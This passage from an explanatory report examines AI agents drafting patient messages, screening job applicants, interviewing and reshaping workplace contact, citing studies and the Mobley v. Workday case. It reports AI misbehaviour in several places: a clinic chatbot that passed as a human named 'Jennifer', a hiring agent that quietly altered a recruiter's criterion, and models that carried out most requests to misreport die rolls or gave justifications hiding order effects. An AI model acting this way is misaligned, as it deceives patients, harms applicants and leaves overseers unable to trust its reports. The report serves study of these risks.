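Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients should be told when AI drafts a clinician's messages, because they have a right to know about matters relevant to their care, including the source of medical advice. They add that clinicians already know much more than patients do, and that concealing how messages are produced widens that gap. Other ethicists cited by Cavalier and colleagues base a duty to disclose on respect for patients' autonomy, regardless of how disclosure affects satisfaction. Campos, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI as Third Agent*, add that patients take disclosure as a sign of whether the health system respects them.

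The main objection is that a label may achieve very little. Cavalier and colleagues discuss the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who accepts transparency in principle but doubts that a bare notice means much to patients, while a full account of the technology and its risks might overwhelm them. A label could also make patients discount good advice. Letting each patient choose whether to be told would respect both views, but Cavalier and colleagues think this would be hard to do.

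The survey results weaken the case for not telling patients that AI drafted a message. People reacted to an unlabelled message much as they did to one that named a human author, which suggests that they assume a person wrote it. A clinic that says nothing may leave them with a false belief. Correcting that belief seems to lower survey scores only slightly, by 0.09 points.

A useful notice would describe what both the AI and the clinician did. For example, "AI drafted this reply and Dr. T. checked it against your record" gives the patient information they can rely on, if it is true. Human review also matters under California's rule on AI messages to patients.

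Secret use of a chatbot is harder to excuse in therapy, where the bond between patient and clinician is part of the treatment. Campos and colleagues list that bond among the things patients value most in care. A client who discovers that a therapist has been pasting the client's messages into a chatbot may wonder which of the therapist's responses were real and who else has seen the messages. A therapist who does this privately also bypasses the hospital's record system, so there may be no log of what the chatbot contributed, and the employer may not know about it.

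### Answers that no clinician checks first

Some health systems are moving beyond drafts. In December 2026, Duke Cancer Institute was extending an AI voice agent to the nurse triage line at all eight of its North Carolina locations (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*). In a pilot, the agent cut the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses, who decide how urgently a caller needs help, by nearly two-thirds. Epic is also exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*).

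In a live phone call, no clinician can approve each answer before the patient hears it. The pilot's headline figure measures only where the calls went, so it can't distinguish between an agent that dealt properly with simple requests and one that left some callers who needed a nurse waiting too long. To find out which happened, a hospital would have to follow up the callers who did not go straight to a nurse. Such evidence is scarce for phone agents and even scarcer for written replies sent without review.

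Patients may not realise that a clinician no longer checks the messages they receive. Campos and colleagues describe a woman who had been messaging "Jennifer" at her clinic about prescriptions and an appointment. Jennifer was kind and chatted about personal things. When the woman arrived for her visit, she asked to say hello to Jennifer and learned that Jennifer was a chatbot.

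## What goes wrong when agents decide, or help decide, about people?

Clinicians see each draft before they approve it, but a recruiter who approves an agent's shortlist may see nothing about the people it leaves out. Those people lose a chance at the job if the agent was wrong to exclude them.

### How a score becomes a decision

An agent can rank applicants, filter some of them out, summarise a file or recommend an outcome, and a person may then confirm the result without looking further. Only filtering rejects anyone outright, but ranking can have the same effect. If 180 people apply and the recruiter reads the top ten files, the applicant in 94th place has no real chance.

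The software company Workday sells hiring tools of this kind, and more than 11,500 organisations use its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares a CV with the job posting and gives the employer one of six results: "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". "Unable to score" distinguishes missing evidence from a poor match, which the payroll agent failed to do.

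Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's platform, and says they all rejected him. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which he filed in 2023, Workday argued that its software doesn't recommend applicants or screen them out. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Mobley claims that the software takes part in the decision. This covers more than automatic rejection, so giving an employer a "low" score for an applicant could be enough. But if the software only applied criteria the employer had chosen, it would be no different from a spreadsheet the employer used to sort people by age.

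That distinction is harder to apply to a language-model agent. The payroll agent took its criteria from the recruiter's notes but changed one of them, so it was only partly like a spreadsheet.

### Why applicants can't tell what happened

A rejection email looks much the same whether a person read the application, an agent ranked it last, or nobody looked at it. Even an instant rejection is little proof that an agent assessed the application, because the answer to a yes-or-no question about a work permit can trigger one too.

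In court filings of 10 November 2026, Workday pointed out that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair objection to treating those accounts as proof that the AI did anything. However, similar accounts are also what one would expect if applicants cannot see how an employer reached its decision.

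To find out, an applicant would need to know whether the feature was on, what score it gave, and whether anyone relied on that score. Workday has acknowledged in court that it can see which customers enabled AI features and, if the customer consents, what score an applicant got. Without that consent, its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' personal data unless a court orders it to. So records exist for the first two questions, but applicants have had to sue to try to get them. Neither record would show how much a recruiter relied on the score.

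More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age discrimination. Workday has asked the court to break up that group, arguing that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also opposes proposed classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of applicants. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Judge Lin let most of the claims go forward in June 2026. In July she refused Workday an early appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. One surviving claim is that the software treats gaps in employment history as a sign of disability. A tool that lost the dates from someone's CV, as the payroll agent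 did, could make it look as if that person had such a gap.

### Does a person's approval correct the agent?

People who make the final hiring decision can still pass on much of an AI tool's bias, though employers often cite human review as a safeguard. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a race-biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates.

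*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that human oversight can help. It scored how fairly different recruiting methods treated men and women, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699. The candidates recruiters picked from those recommendations scored 0.791, and those they found by searching without AI scored 0.813. The fairest sets came from recruiters who first reviewed the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves.

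The two results may differ because one concerns race and the other gender, or because the recruiters in the second study could look beyond the AI's list. The payroll recruiter never looked beyond the agent's list.

An employer can't tell from approval rates whether an agent's recommendations are good. If recruiters accept 99% of them, the agent may be excellent or the recruiters may have stopped reading. A better check would be to have recruiters assess a random sample of applicants before they see the agent's ranking, and then compare their assessments with it.

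### Five models in the role of a professor

Hiring is hard to study because applicants differ in many ways. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) studied a simpler decision by giving five language models the role of a professor who receives emails asking for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV.

Each model approved every request when it received them one at a time, so the researchers made the models choose between two people who differed only in whether they came from the Global North or the Global South. These labels roughly separate richer and poorer countries, but the researchers' list puts Singapore and Qatar in the South. The researchers varied the countries, the resource and the pair's shared academic status, and presented every pair in both orders, for a total of 307,200 prompts. In a second test, the models chose among an undergraduate,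 a PhD candidate, a postdoctoral researcher and a tenured professor from the same country.

| Model | Chose the Global South requester | Same, if both countries were equally rich | Favoured status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 60% | PhD candidate |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 48% | PhD candidate; tenured professor for the CV |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 35% | PhD candidate |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 11–13% | PhD candidate |
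| Gemma 3n E2B | 15% | 11–13% | Postdoctoral researcher for the CV; otherwise unstable |

The three large models mostly favoured people from poorer countries. When the countries' incomes were equal, their preference for the South was weak or absent, and GPT-4o leaned towards the North. The two small models favoured the North regardless of income. Small models can run on a laptop or phone, which makes them natural choices for a personal email assistant.

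AlDahoul and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the poorer requester is a defensible way to break a tie, and the forced choice gave the models no other basis for deciding. A real CV contains far more information, but an agent that fills a shortlist still has to choose between people who look equally good, and its user may not know what rule it applies.

### Did the models' reasons reveal their preferences?

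The models wrote a short justification for each choice. Justifications for picking someone from the South cited limited resources and barriers to access, while those for picking someone from the North cited strong research traditions and established networks. Anyone who read a few hundred of these would have a good idea of what each model favoured, but the requester who lost out would see only a refusal or no reply.

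The justifications could also expose a mistake. In 40% of the cases where Gemma chose someone from Georgia, it mentioned that the person was close to the university. It had apparently confused the country with the US state, and a user who read the explanation could have corrected the error.

Listing the Southern requester first multiplied the odds of choosing that person by 4.5 across the models. For paywalled articles, Llama chose the Southern requester in 7–14% of cases when that person was listed second and 71–87% when the same person was listed first. None of the common phrases that AlDahoul and colleagues report mentions the order. In the second test, undergraduates' requests were granted 355 times, and the undergraduate was listed first in 353 of those cases.

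Claude sometimes refused to choose, usually because it considered a choice based only on nationality discriminatory. That is a good reason, but it applied equally to every pair, and Claude refused only 3.3% of the time. It did so more often when the Northern requester came first (5.7%) than when the Southern one did (1.0%). The models had to give their decision before their justification, so AlDahoul and colleagues treat the justifications as stated reasons, not as explanations of what the models did.

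In peer review, researchers assess each other's papers before publication, and an author has little besides the written review to judge the decision by. When AI writes the review, the reasons given may not include everything that affected the score. AlDahoul and colleagues summarise several studies in which AI-assisted or simulated reviews favoured elite institutions, senior or prominent authors and people with stronger publication records. A review can discuss only the paper's methods even if the university's name raised its score. The author cannot detect this, but an editor can check for it by running the same paper through the model with the names removed.

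### Vague goals and cheating

Improper preferences can come from the person who instructs an agent as well as from the model, and delegation may make it easier for that person to ask for something improper.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a die-roll task. In each of ten rounds, participants privately saw the result of a roll and earned as many cents as the number reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report for them.

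| How people reported the rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| They did it themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| They chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The share of people who cheated at least partly rose from 5% to about 85%. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine, without plainly telling it to lie by writing a rule such as "if the die shows 1, report 6". A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, had nearly the same results.

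Most people instruct agents in ordinary language. When participants did so, about a quarter asked for dishonest reports, much as with the explicit rules, and they asked this of machines no more often than of human agents. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Human agents often refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. In a second task, which involved declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, the machines complied about 60% of the time, still more often than people did.

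Adding an explicit ban to the end of the user's instructions reduced compliance the most, and a general reminder about fairness reduced it less. These four models are now old, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to current agents. Their age doesn't affect the finding about the dial, which measures what people asked for rather than what a model did. Language models are also not always less honest than people. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that agents reported their preferences truthfully more often than human subjects did in comparable simulated markets that paired participants with each other.

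These experiments didn't involve hiring, and a die roll worth a few cents is very different from a discriminatory shortlist. But the same worry applies fairly readily to hiring. A manager who would never write "reject everyone over 50" might ask an agent for energetic people who will fit in with a young team, which could have a similar effect.

### Who is responsible?

If that agent then ranks older applicants lower, the manager, the company and the supplier could each sincerely deny being at fault. The manager can say that nobody mentioned age. The company can say that it bought a reputable tool and that a person approved the results. The supplier can say, as Workday told the court, that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

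According to Sellers, employment lawyers and the federal agency that enforces discrimination law hold US employers responsible for checking tools they buy from others. *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the supplier can be liable as well. Applicants would be better off if both were liable, since they can't know which one caused their rejection.

Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which is an advantage here. An instruction to an agent can stay in the log, whereas a manager's quiet word to a colleague leaves no record.

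The experiments also support asking managers to write specific criteria instead of broad goals, though a quarter of people still cheated when they had to spell out every rule. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people should always have the option not to delegate. After trying the task both with and without delegating, 74% of their participants said they would rather do it themselves next time.

### Interviews by AI, decisions by people

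The best field evidence from hiring favours AI. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The company received about 70,000 applications, and the researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start that it was an AI. In every case, a human recruiter decided after reviewing the interview and a standardised test, and the applicants knew this.

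| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Reported discrimination based on gender | 5.98% | 3.30% |

Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Recruiters gave higher interview scores to the applicants they hadn't interviewed themselves. If they had been too generous, the extra hires should have dropped out sooner, but they didn't. The revised version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. It attributes the benefit to the AI covering the required topics more consistently than many different recruiters did, while still responding to what each applicant said.

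The AI interviews had drawbacks. Applicants found the AI less natural, 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. A month is also a short time to judge a hire. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the partner company.

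The agent in the experiment collected information but did not judge people. Recruiters had a complete interview and a test score for each candidate, and the extra reviewing time suggests they used both. But the payroll recruiter had only a paragraph on each of ten people. So the results are a good argument for letting agents ask the questions, but they don't show what happens when an agent also decides which candidates' answers a recruiter sees.

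### Are people any easier to check?

Human decisions are opaque and biased too. In a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, cited in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), employers responded differently to CVs when only the names changed, for example from Emily to Lakisha. In another study, academics were less likely to email a paywalled article to people with Nigerian or Pakistani names than to people with German names. AlDahoul and colleagues based their experiment on that study and found that the large models tended to do the opposite. A human recruiter might also have missed the payroll applicant's dates and given an equally confident and mistaken reason for turning her down.

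This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks hiring was transparent before agents were used, but it leaves out that some checks have since become easier and others harder.

It is much easier to repeat a decision with a model that has no memory of the first run than with a recruiter, who will remember the CV. AlDahoul and colleagues ran some of their prompts three times, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.95 for agreement, where 1 is perfect. It is also easy to change one detail and leave the rest alone, which is how the researchers discovered the effect of the order. Doing the same with recruiters means sending out invented applications and waiting for replies.

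A model can be consistent without being fair. Gemma had the highest agreement of the five models and the strongest preference for the Global North. With one ordering of the four academic statuses, it chose the second option every time.

Outsiders have a harder time finding out whether an agent treats people unfairly, because only someone with access to the agent, its settings and realistic files can run these tests. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the three disputed features came from two companies that trained them on different data, and each employer switches them on and configures them separately, so there may be no single system to test. Workday also told the court that the applicants' expert didn't analyse age, because the data the company handed over doesn't include it. An employer that avoids collecting such data to protect applicants also makes it harder to show that a tool treats them unfairly.

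Applicants can also encounter the same flaw at several employers. Someone rejected by one prejudiced recruiter can apply elsewhere, but this helps less if the other companies use the same model. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that language models favour CVs they wrote themselves. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people with human-written CVs. A human recruiter might also favour a certain style, but recruiters at hundreds of other companies would be unlikely to share that preference. Applicants usually can't find out which model will read their CV.

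The payroll company could have found the fault before it sent the first rejection by reformatting a few dozen old CVs into two columns, running the whole agent again and looking for people whose rank had dropped. The applicant couldn't have run this test herself because she had neither the agent nor anyone else's CV.

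## Do agents displace human contact that matters?

Without an agent, a recruiter filling a payroll job would probably ask the hiring manager if they were unsure whether it required German. That would take a minute, and the manager might realise that the job description was unclear. The recruiter would also learn a little about how the payroll team works. An agent that settles the question alone saves the minute, but then the recruiter and the manager learn nothing from each other.

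### What people get from asking

Researchers call it help-seeking when someone chooses to take a work problem to a colleague. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews research linking help-seeking to better performance, more creativity and greater trust. The review begins with Bell Labs, the American research laboratory, where Kelley and Caplan tried in 1986 to work out what made some staff outstanding. They found that the best performers had built networks of colleagues with whom they exchanged ideas and help, though they had expected to find superior cognitive ability. Much of this evidence is correlational, so the link may partly reflect that capable people find it easier to get help.

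In *The Last Human Job* (2024), the sociologist Allison Pugh uses the term "connective labor" for the work of coming to understand another person and showing them that understanding, as teachers and therapists do. For Pugh, this work helps teaching and therapy succeed, so an employer who automates it can make them less effective.

Some of the human contact that matters happens when managers give feedback or bad news. A manager who tells someone in person that they won't be promoted has to answer questions, and may learn that the person has been doing work nobody had noticed. An agent could word the message better, but the manager wouldn't learn about that work.

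Asking also has a price. Chow and colleagues describe the "help-seeker's dilemma", in which people weigh the help they might get against the risk of looking incompetent or owing a favour. A little algebra shows how AI changes that choice. Suppose a question is worth b to the task and costs the person asking c, in effort and embarrassment. Answering takes h of the colleague's time, and the conversation also produces v in trust, skill and knowledge of each other. Someone who thinks only about the task will ask if

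b > c

but the two people together gain if

b + v > c + h

When AI has already given a decent answer, b falls because the colleague has less to add. Once b is below c, the person stops asking. Losing the conversation does harm if v is large and is a relief if h is large. Comparing only b and c is too simple, because people do care about v to some extent. But the disagreement about displaced contact is largely about how big v and h are, and none of the experiments below measured either directly.

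### The case for fewer conversations

Much contact at work is a burden. Chow and colleagues discuss "collaborative overload", the exhaustion that constant requests for help and collaboration can cause. They also cite a study by Zhai and Qu in which seeking help from AI instead of colleagues gave workers more autonomy and made them feel less indebted. A new employee who is afraid of looking foolish may ask AI a question they would never have asked a person, in which case AI has not replaced a conversation.

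People can also spend the time that agents save on talking to other people. A recruiter who no longer writes 170 rejections could phone the applicants who reached an interview. This is the most attractive version of the argument for agents, but it holds only if the recruiter makes the calls.

### Would people still ask a colleague?

Chow and colleagues asked 248 US knowledge workers, all frequent AI users, to imagine working on a presentation due that day. Most read ten short scenarios, eight in which they had used AI for the task and two in which they had not. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback. This produced 2,444 usable sets of ratings.

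Intentions to seek help were 0.24 points lower when AI had been involved (standard error 0.04). The drop varied by task:

| Task | Change in help-seeking with AI | p |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming ideas | −0.41 | below 0.001 |
| Getting feedback on the work | −0.26 | 0.002 |
| Getting reassurance about one's own view | −0.17 | 0.219 |
| Searching for information | −0.12 | 0.620 |

These changes are modest. Average scores for all four tasks stayed above 3.6, so most people still expected to involve the colleague. The large drop for brainstorming is a little surprising, because colleagues' unexpected ideas are a good reason to ask them. Chow and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to judge whether AI's ideas are good enough, and that polished ideas may look complete. One participant expected better ideas from AI than from coworkers.

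Help-seeking was also 0.31 points lower when people used AI privately than when they used it in a shared workspace where colleagues could see the conversation. About half of the AI scenarios were private and half were shared, so the averages imply a drop of roughly 0.39 points for private use and 0.09 for shared use, compared with no AI. These estimates are rough because the researchers did not directly compare shared use with no AI.

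Participants explained that in a shared workspace the colleague would already know the background and could see that the person asking had tried to solve the problem themselves. This reduces the effort of asking, c, but may increase the colleague's effort, h. Chow et al. warn that someone could tag a colleague into a long AI conversation and leave them to work out the question.

Whether AI assisted with the task or completed it made no significant difference. Having AI complete the task is the closest this experiment comes to an agent, but participants still imagined giving AI the task and seeing the result. If an agent handled the whole matter, its user might never have occasion to ask.

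The title's "social erosion" is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. A separate score for connection with the colleague fell by 0.25 points, but it was based on two questions: whether people would feel comfortable involving the colleague in this task, and whether they would rather do it alone. Someone who likes a colleague but has already finished the work could still get a low score.

Chow and colleagues also describe the relationships of non-managers as more vulnerable. Non-managers scored 0.50 points below managers on help-seeking, but there were only 21 managers. The comparison also used only the AI scenarios, so non-managers may be just as reluctant to ask for help when no AI is involved.

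### An experiment in which connections grew

A field experiment at a European technology services firm found the opposite. In *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* (2026), Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues followed 316 employees for three months. Some received an AI assistant that could draw on the company's knowledge, and the others worked as usual.

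HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI* reports that employees with the assistant became significantly more central in the firm's networks. On average, they gained about 7.8 collaboration connections, compared with 1.1 in the other group, and 5.2 knowledge-sharing connections, compared with 0.8. They approached more colleagues, and more colleagues approached them.

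Technical support specialists gained more as sources of knowledge than sales staff did, while sales staff had the larger increase in completed projects. More people asking a specialist for help could benefit both sides, or it could be the start of collaborative overload.

The reason the networks grew is less clear. An earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, proposed that AI acts as a translator that makes collaboration easier. The revised version proposes instead that AI automates some of people's own work, which frees time for collaboration. Both versions also propose that AI makes people more useful to ask. This last effect might weaken if everyone had the assistant, because employees would have less reason to ask a colleague about a customer's history when they could look it up themselves in seconds.

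The two versions also differ on whether the researchers assigned the assistant to whole teams or to individual members. If people with the assistant worked alongside people without it, some of the new connections may have come from the temporary advantage of having it. A count of connections also doesn't show what people discussed. Ten quick exchanges about a customer's contract would make someone more central than one long conversation about a career.

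### Less email, the same number of conversations

The largest of these experiments, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), randomly gave half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs for email, documents and meetings. It tracked what the workers did in their office software for six months.

Before the trial, the workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours. People who used it in at least half of the weeks saved an estimated 3.6 hours a week, or 31%.

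Contact with colleagues hardly changed. Regular users replied to 0.24 fewer email conversations a week, from an average of 13.6, and spent 0.19 hours more in meetings, but neither difference was statistically significant. A large fall is unlikely, because even at the low end of the 95% confidence interval, regular users would have answered about 6% fewer conversations and spent practically the same time in meetings.

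The trial therefore gives little support either to the fear that people with an assistant stop dealing with each other or to the hope that they spend the time they save on colleagues. Regular users gained nearly four hours a week of what the researchers call concentration time, meaning blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day without email activity. They could have spent some of that time talking to colleagues in person, which the software wouldn't record.

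The researchers also did not see the content of anyone's work, so a reply that a worker wrote with care and one that Copilot drafted would count the same. If the value of an exchange lies partly in the attention people give each other, that value could fall while the number of exchanges stays the same.

Dillon and colleagues consider two reasons why meetings didn't get shorter. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) suggests that AI summaries make meetings more useful, so people may move more work into them. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* favours the simpler explanation that shortening a meeting requires everyone to agree, whereas anyone can change how they handle their own inbox. The median worker in the trial had only one close coworker with Copilot. Workers with more such coworkers did not behave detectably differently, but even in that group an average of only 37% of close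 coworkers had it.

### Replacing the other person altogether

Workers who are given an AI assistant still have their colleagues. Two other experiments compared working with a person to working with AI, which is closer to what happens when an employer replaces a colleague with an agent.

In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues studied 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The participants spent a day developing product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. The table compares each arrangement with working alone without AI, in standard deviations. The emotion scores measure how people's feelings changed over the task.

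| Arrangement | Quality of the solution | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | +0.64 | −0.24 |

People who worked alone with AI reported increases in enthusiasm, energy and excitement at least as large as those who worked with a colleague. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can fill part of a teammate's social and motivational role, which seems fair as a description of how a day's work feels. But the participants had enrolled partly to learn about generative AI, so those who used it had a reason to be excited, and the excitement might not last. Working alone with AI also doesn't build a relationship with a colleague they could contact later.

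The quality scores may matter more for human contact than the emotions do. For someone who already had AI, adding a second person raised average quality by only 0.02 standard deviations. A manager with a tight budget could reasonably stop pairing people, even if both would have liked working together. They would then lose contact because of how the employer organises the work, without either choosing to avoid the other.

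The second person added more than the averages suggest. About 15% of pairs with AI produced a solution in the top tenth, compared with under 8% of individuals with AI, although this difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.061). Pairs without AI were also the best at choosing among their own ideas, picking their strongest one about half the time, compared with about 37% of the time for people with AI.

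Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied something closer to an agent that acts. They randomly assigned 2,234 people either a human partner or an agent running on GPT-4o. Participants had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank. The agent could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images. Participants weren't told which kind of partner they had until afterwards.

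People working with the agent sent 18% fewer social and emotional messages, sent 25% more messages about the task, and delegated 17% more work. They lost more human contact than the 18% drop suggests, because the friendly messages they did send went to software. Some of them didn't realise their partner was AI, and those who did concentrated more on the task and delegated more.

Social messages were associated with lower-quality advertisements, but the participants were strangers who had 40 minutes together and no reason to expect to meet again. Ju and Aral point out that small talk builds the trust that lets people admit mistakes and suggest untested ideas. In a permanent team, those benefits might take months to appear.

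### Why the results differ

| Study | What the researchers measured | Duration | Who else had the AI | Human contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | Intentions in imagined scenarios | About 20 minutes | An imaginary workplace | Lower |
| Büchsenschuss and colleagues | Connections between employees | Three months | Possibly the whole team | Higher |
| Dillon and colleagues | Email, meetings and documents | Six months | Typically one close coworker | No clear change |
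| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Quality of work and emotions | One day | The partner, if there was one | Not measured |
| Ju and Aral | Messages, edits and delegation | 40 minutes | Nobody, since the AI was the partner | AI took the partner's place |

What people intend to do can easily differ from what they actually do. Someone reading about an imaginary deadline may decide that an AI's answer is good enough, but in a real office they might run into the colleague at the coffee machine and mention the problem anyway. People could also overestimate how often they ask for help.

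The type of tool is another plausible explanation. The assistant at the technology firm knew the company's customers and products, so it could give people something worth discussing. However, Chow and colleagues found no significant overall difference in help-seeking between general AI and AI with access to company information. If company knowledge does matter, the reason may be that it changes what people can do over several months, which a scenario would not show.

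The two main results could also both be true. Let n be the number of projects someone handles and k the number of conversations they have about each one. Total contact is then

C = n × k

Suppose a salesperson handles ten projects and has three conversations about each, for a total of 30. With AI, they have only 2.5 conversations per project but handle 14 projects, for a total of 35. They ask for help less often on each task, as in the scenarios, but still talk to more people, as at the technology firm. These numbers are invented, but HCL Review reports that sales staff with the assistant took on about 3.6 more projects. The 35 shorter exchanges may not build as much trust as the original 30.

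Two registered trials should help because they are designed to measure interactions at work directly. De Stefano and Oseguera (2026), in *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, planned to hire 330 freelancers to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI, and with a supervisor they could consult. They planned to log how often the freelancers consulted each other and the supervisor, at what stage, and about what. This would show whether people stop asking routine questions but still ask difficult ones, as defenders of AI hope.

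The work was due to finish on 30 November 2026, but the trial runs until 28 February 2027 and its registry entry contains no results. With this sample, the researchers expect to be able to detect effects of about 0.4 standard deviations, so they could miss smaller ones. In some pairs, participants will also earn bonuses based on their partner's opinion of them. If AI reduces contact less in those pairs, employers could protect collaboration by rewarding it.

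*Generative AI and the Social Fabric of Organizations* (Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer trial under way at 80 branches of a bank in Uganda. Half the branches receive an AI tool for loan officers, and the trial continues until the end of 2027. Because the researchers assign the tool to whole branches, the trial should show what happens when a worker's immediate colleagues also have it.

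### Who teaches the next recruiter?

The average amount of contact can stay the same while particular kinds disappear. Mentoring is probably most at risk, because it often begins with a simple question that AI can answer. In *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), an account of the company's own technical staff, some employees described taking questions to Claude that they used to take to colleagues. One senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came by less often, but also thought they were getting better answers and learning faster. These are impressions from employees of the company that makes Claude, who use AI far more than most people do.

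The engineer's mixed feelings suggest a benefit of asking colleagues that the experiments didn't measure. A junior recruiter who asks a senior one why a CV looks odd gets an answer, and may also hear about the time a good applicant's dates went missing. The senior recruiter learns what the junior one doesn't yet understand. AI may teach the rule about dates better, but without anyone finding out that the junior recruiter needs help with something else. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people who learn mostly from AI become worse at judging its work.

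Chow and colleagues suggest building human contact into work with AI, much as programmers review each other's code. For brainstorming, people could write down their own ideas and discuss them before anyone opens an AI tool. That takes time, but it preserves conversation in the task where help-seeking fell most. Requiring a meeting would make less sense for facts that anyone could look up.

### When agents talk to each other

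Nearly all of this evidence concerns assistants. With an assistant, a person asks for help, sees the answer and can still decide to talk to someone. An agent that acts alone can remove that decision, and if both sides have agents, the exchange can happen without either person. US workers in Epoch AI's survey had moved some tasks from coworkers or contractors to AI. Those tasks must often have involved some talking, though the survey didn't measure lost conversations.

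An employee's agent might write a weekly progress report from the week's work, and the manager's agent might condense it into three lines and send back a thank-you. If the report only served to transfer information, this is a good use of agents. But an employee writing it themselves might have mentioned that a project was in trouble, or a manager reading the full report might have noticed a change in tone. An email log would still show a report and a prompt reply, so even the measures in the Copilot trial would show no loss of contact.

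Feedback is riskier to hand over to agents. A manager's agent could send an employee a fair list of mistakes, and the employee's agent could reply with a sensible plan to correct them. The manager would then believe the employee had understood the criticism, although the employee might have barely read it. People may also find such messages insincere, but the manager would still be misled even if neither person minded.

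The payroll applicant could have an agent too, which might put her question to the recruiter's agent and pass on the answer within seconds. If the recruiter answered such messages personally, hearing from three experienced applicants in one week might lead them to question the CV extraction. Here an agent would answer each complaint politely as a separate case, so a person at the company would need to read some of the exchanges to notice the pattern.

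## What explanations and disclosures does the law require?

The payroll applicant can ask the company's agent for a reason, but whether anyone has to give her the real one depends on where she lives and on the date, because several of the relevant laws are only now taking effect, in late 2026.

A law can require a company to disclose that AI is involved, explain a decision, keep records, or have a person review the case. Meeting one of these duties does little to meet the others. For example, a company can label an email "sent by an AI agent" without explaining the decision in it, and it can keep excellent logs without showing them to applicants.

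### When does a score count as a decision?

In the EU, people's strongest rights in this area come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law permits them or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets people find out whether a company makes such decisions about them and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025.

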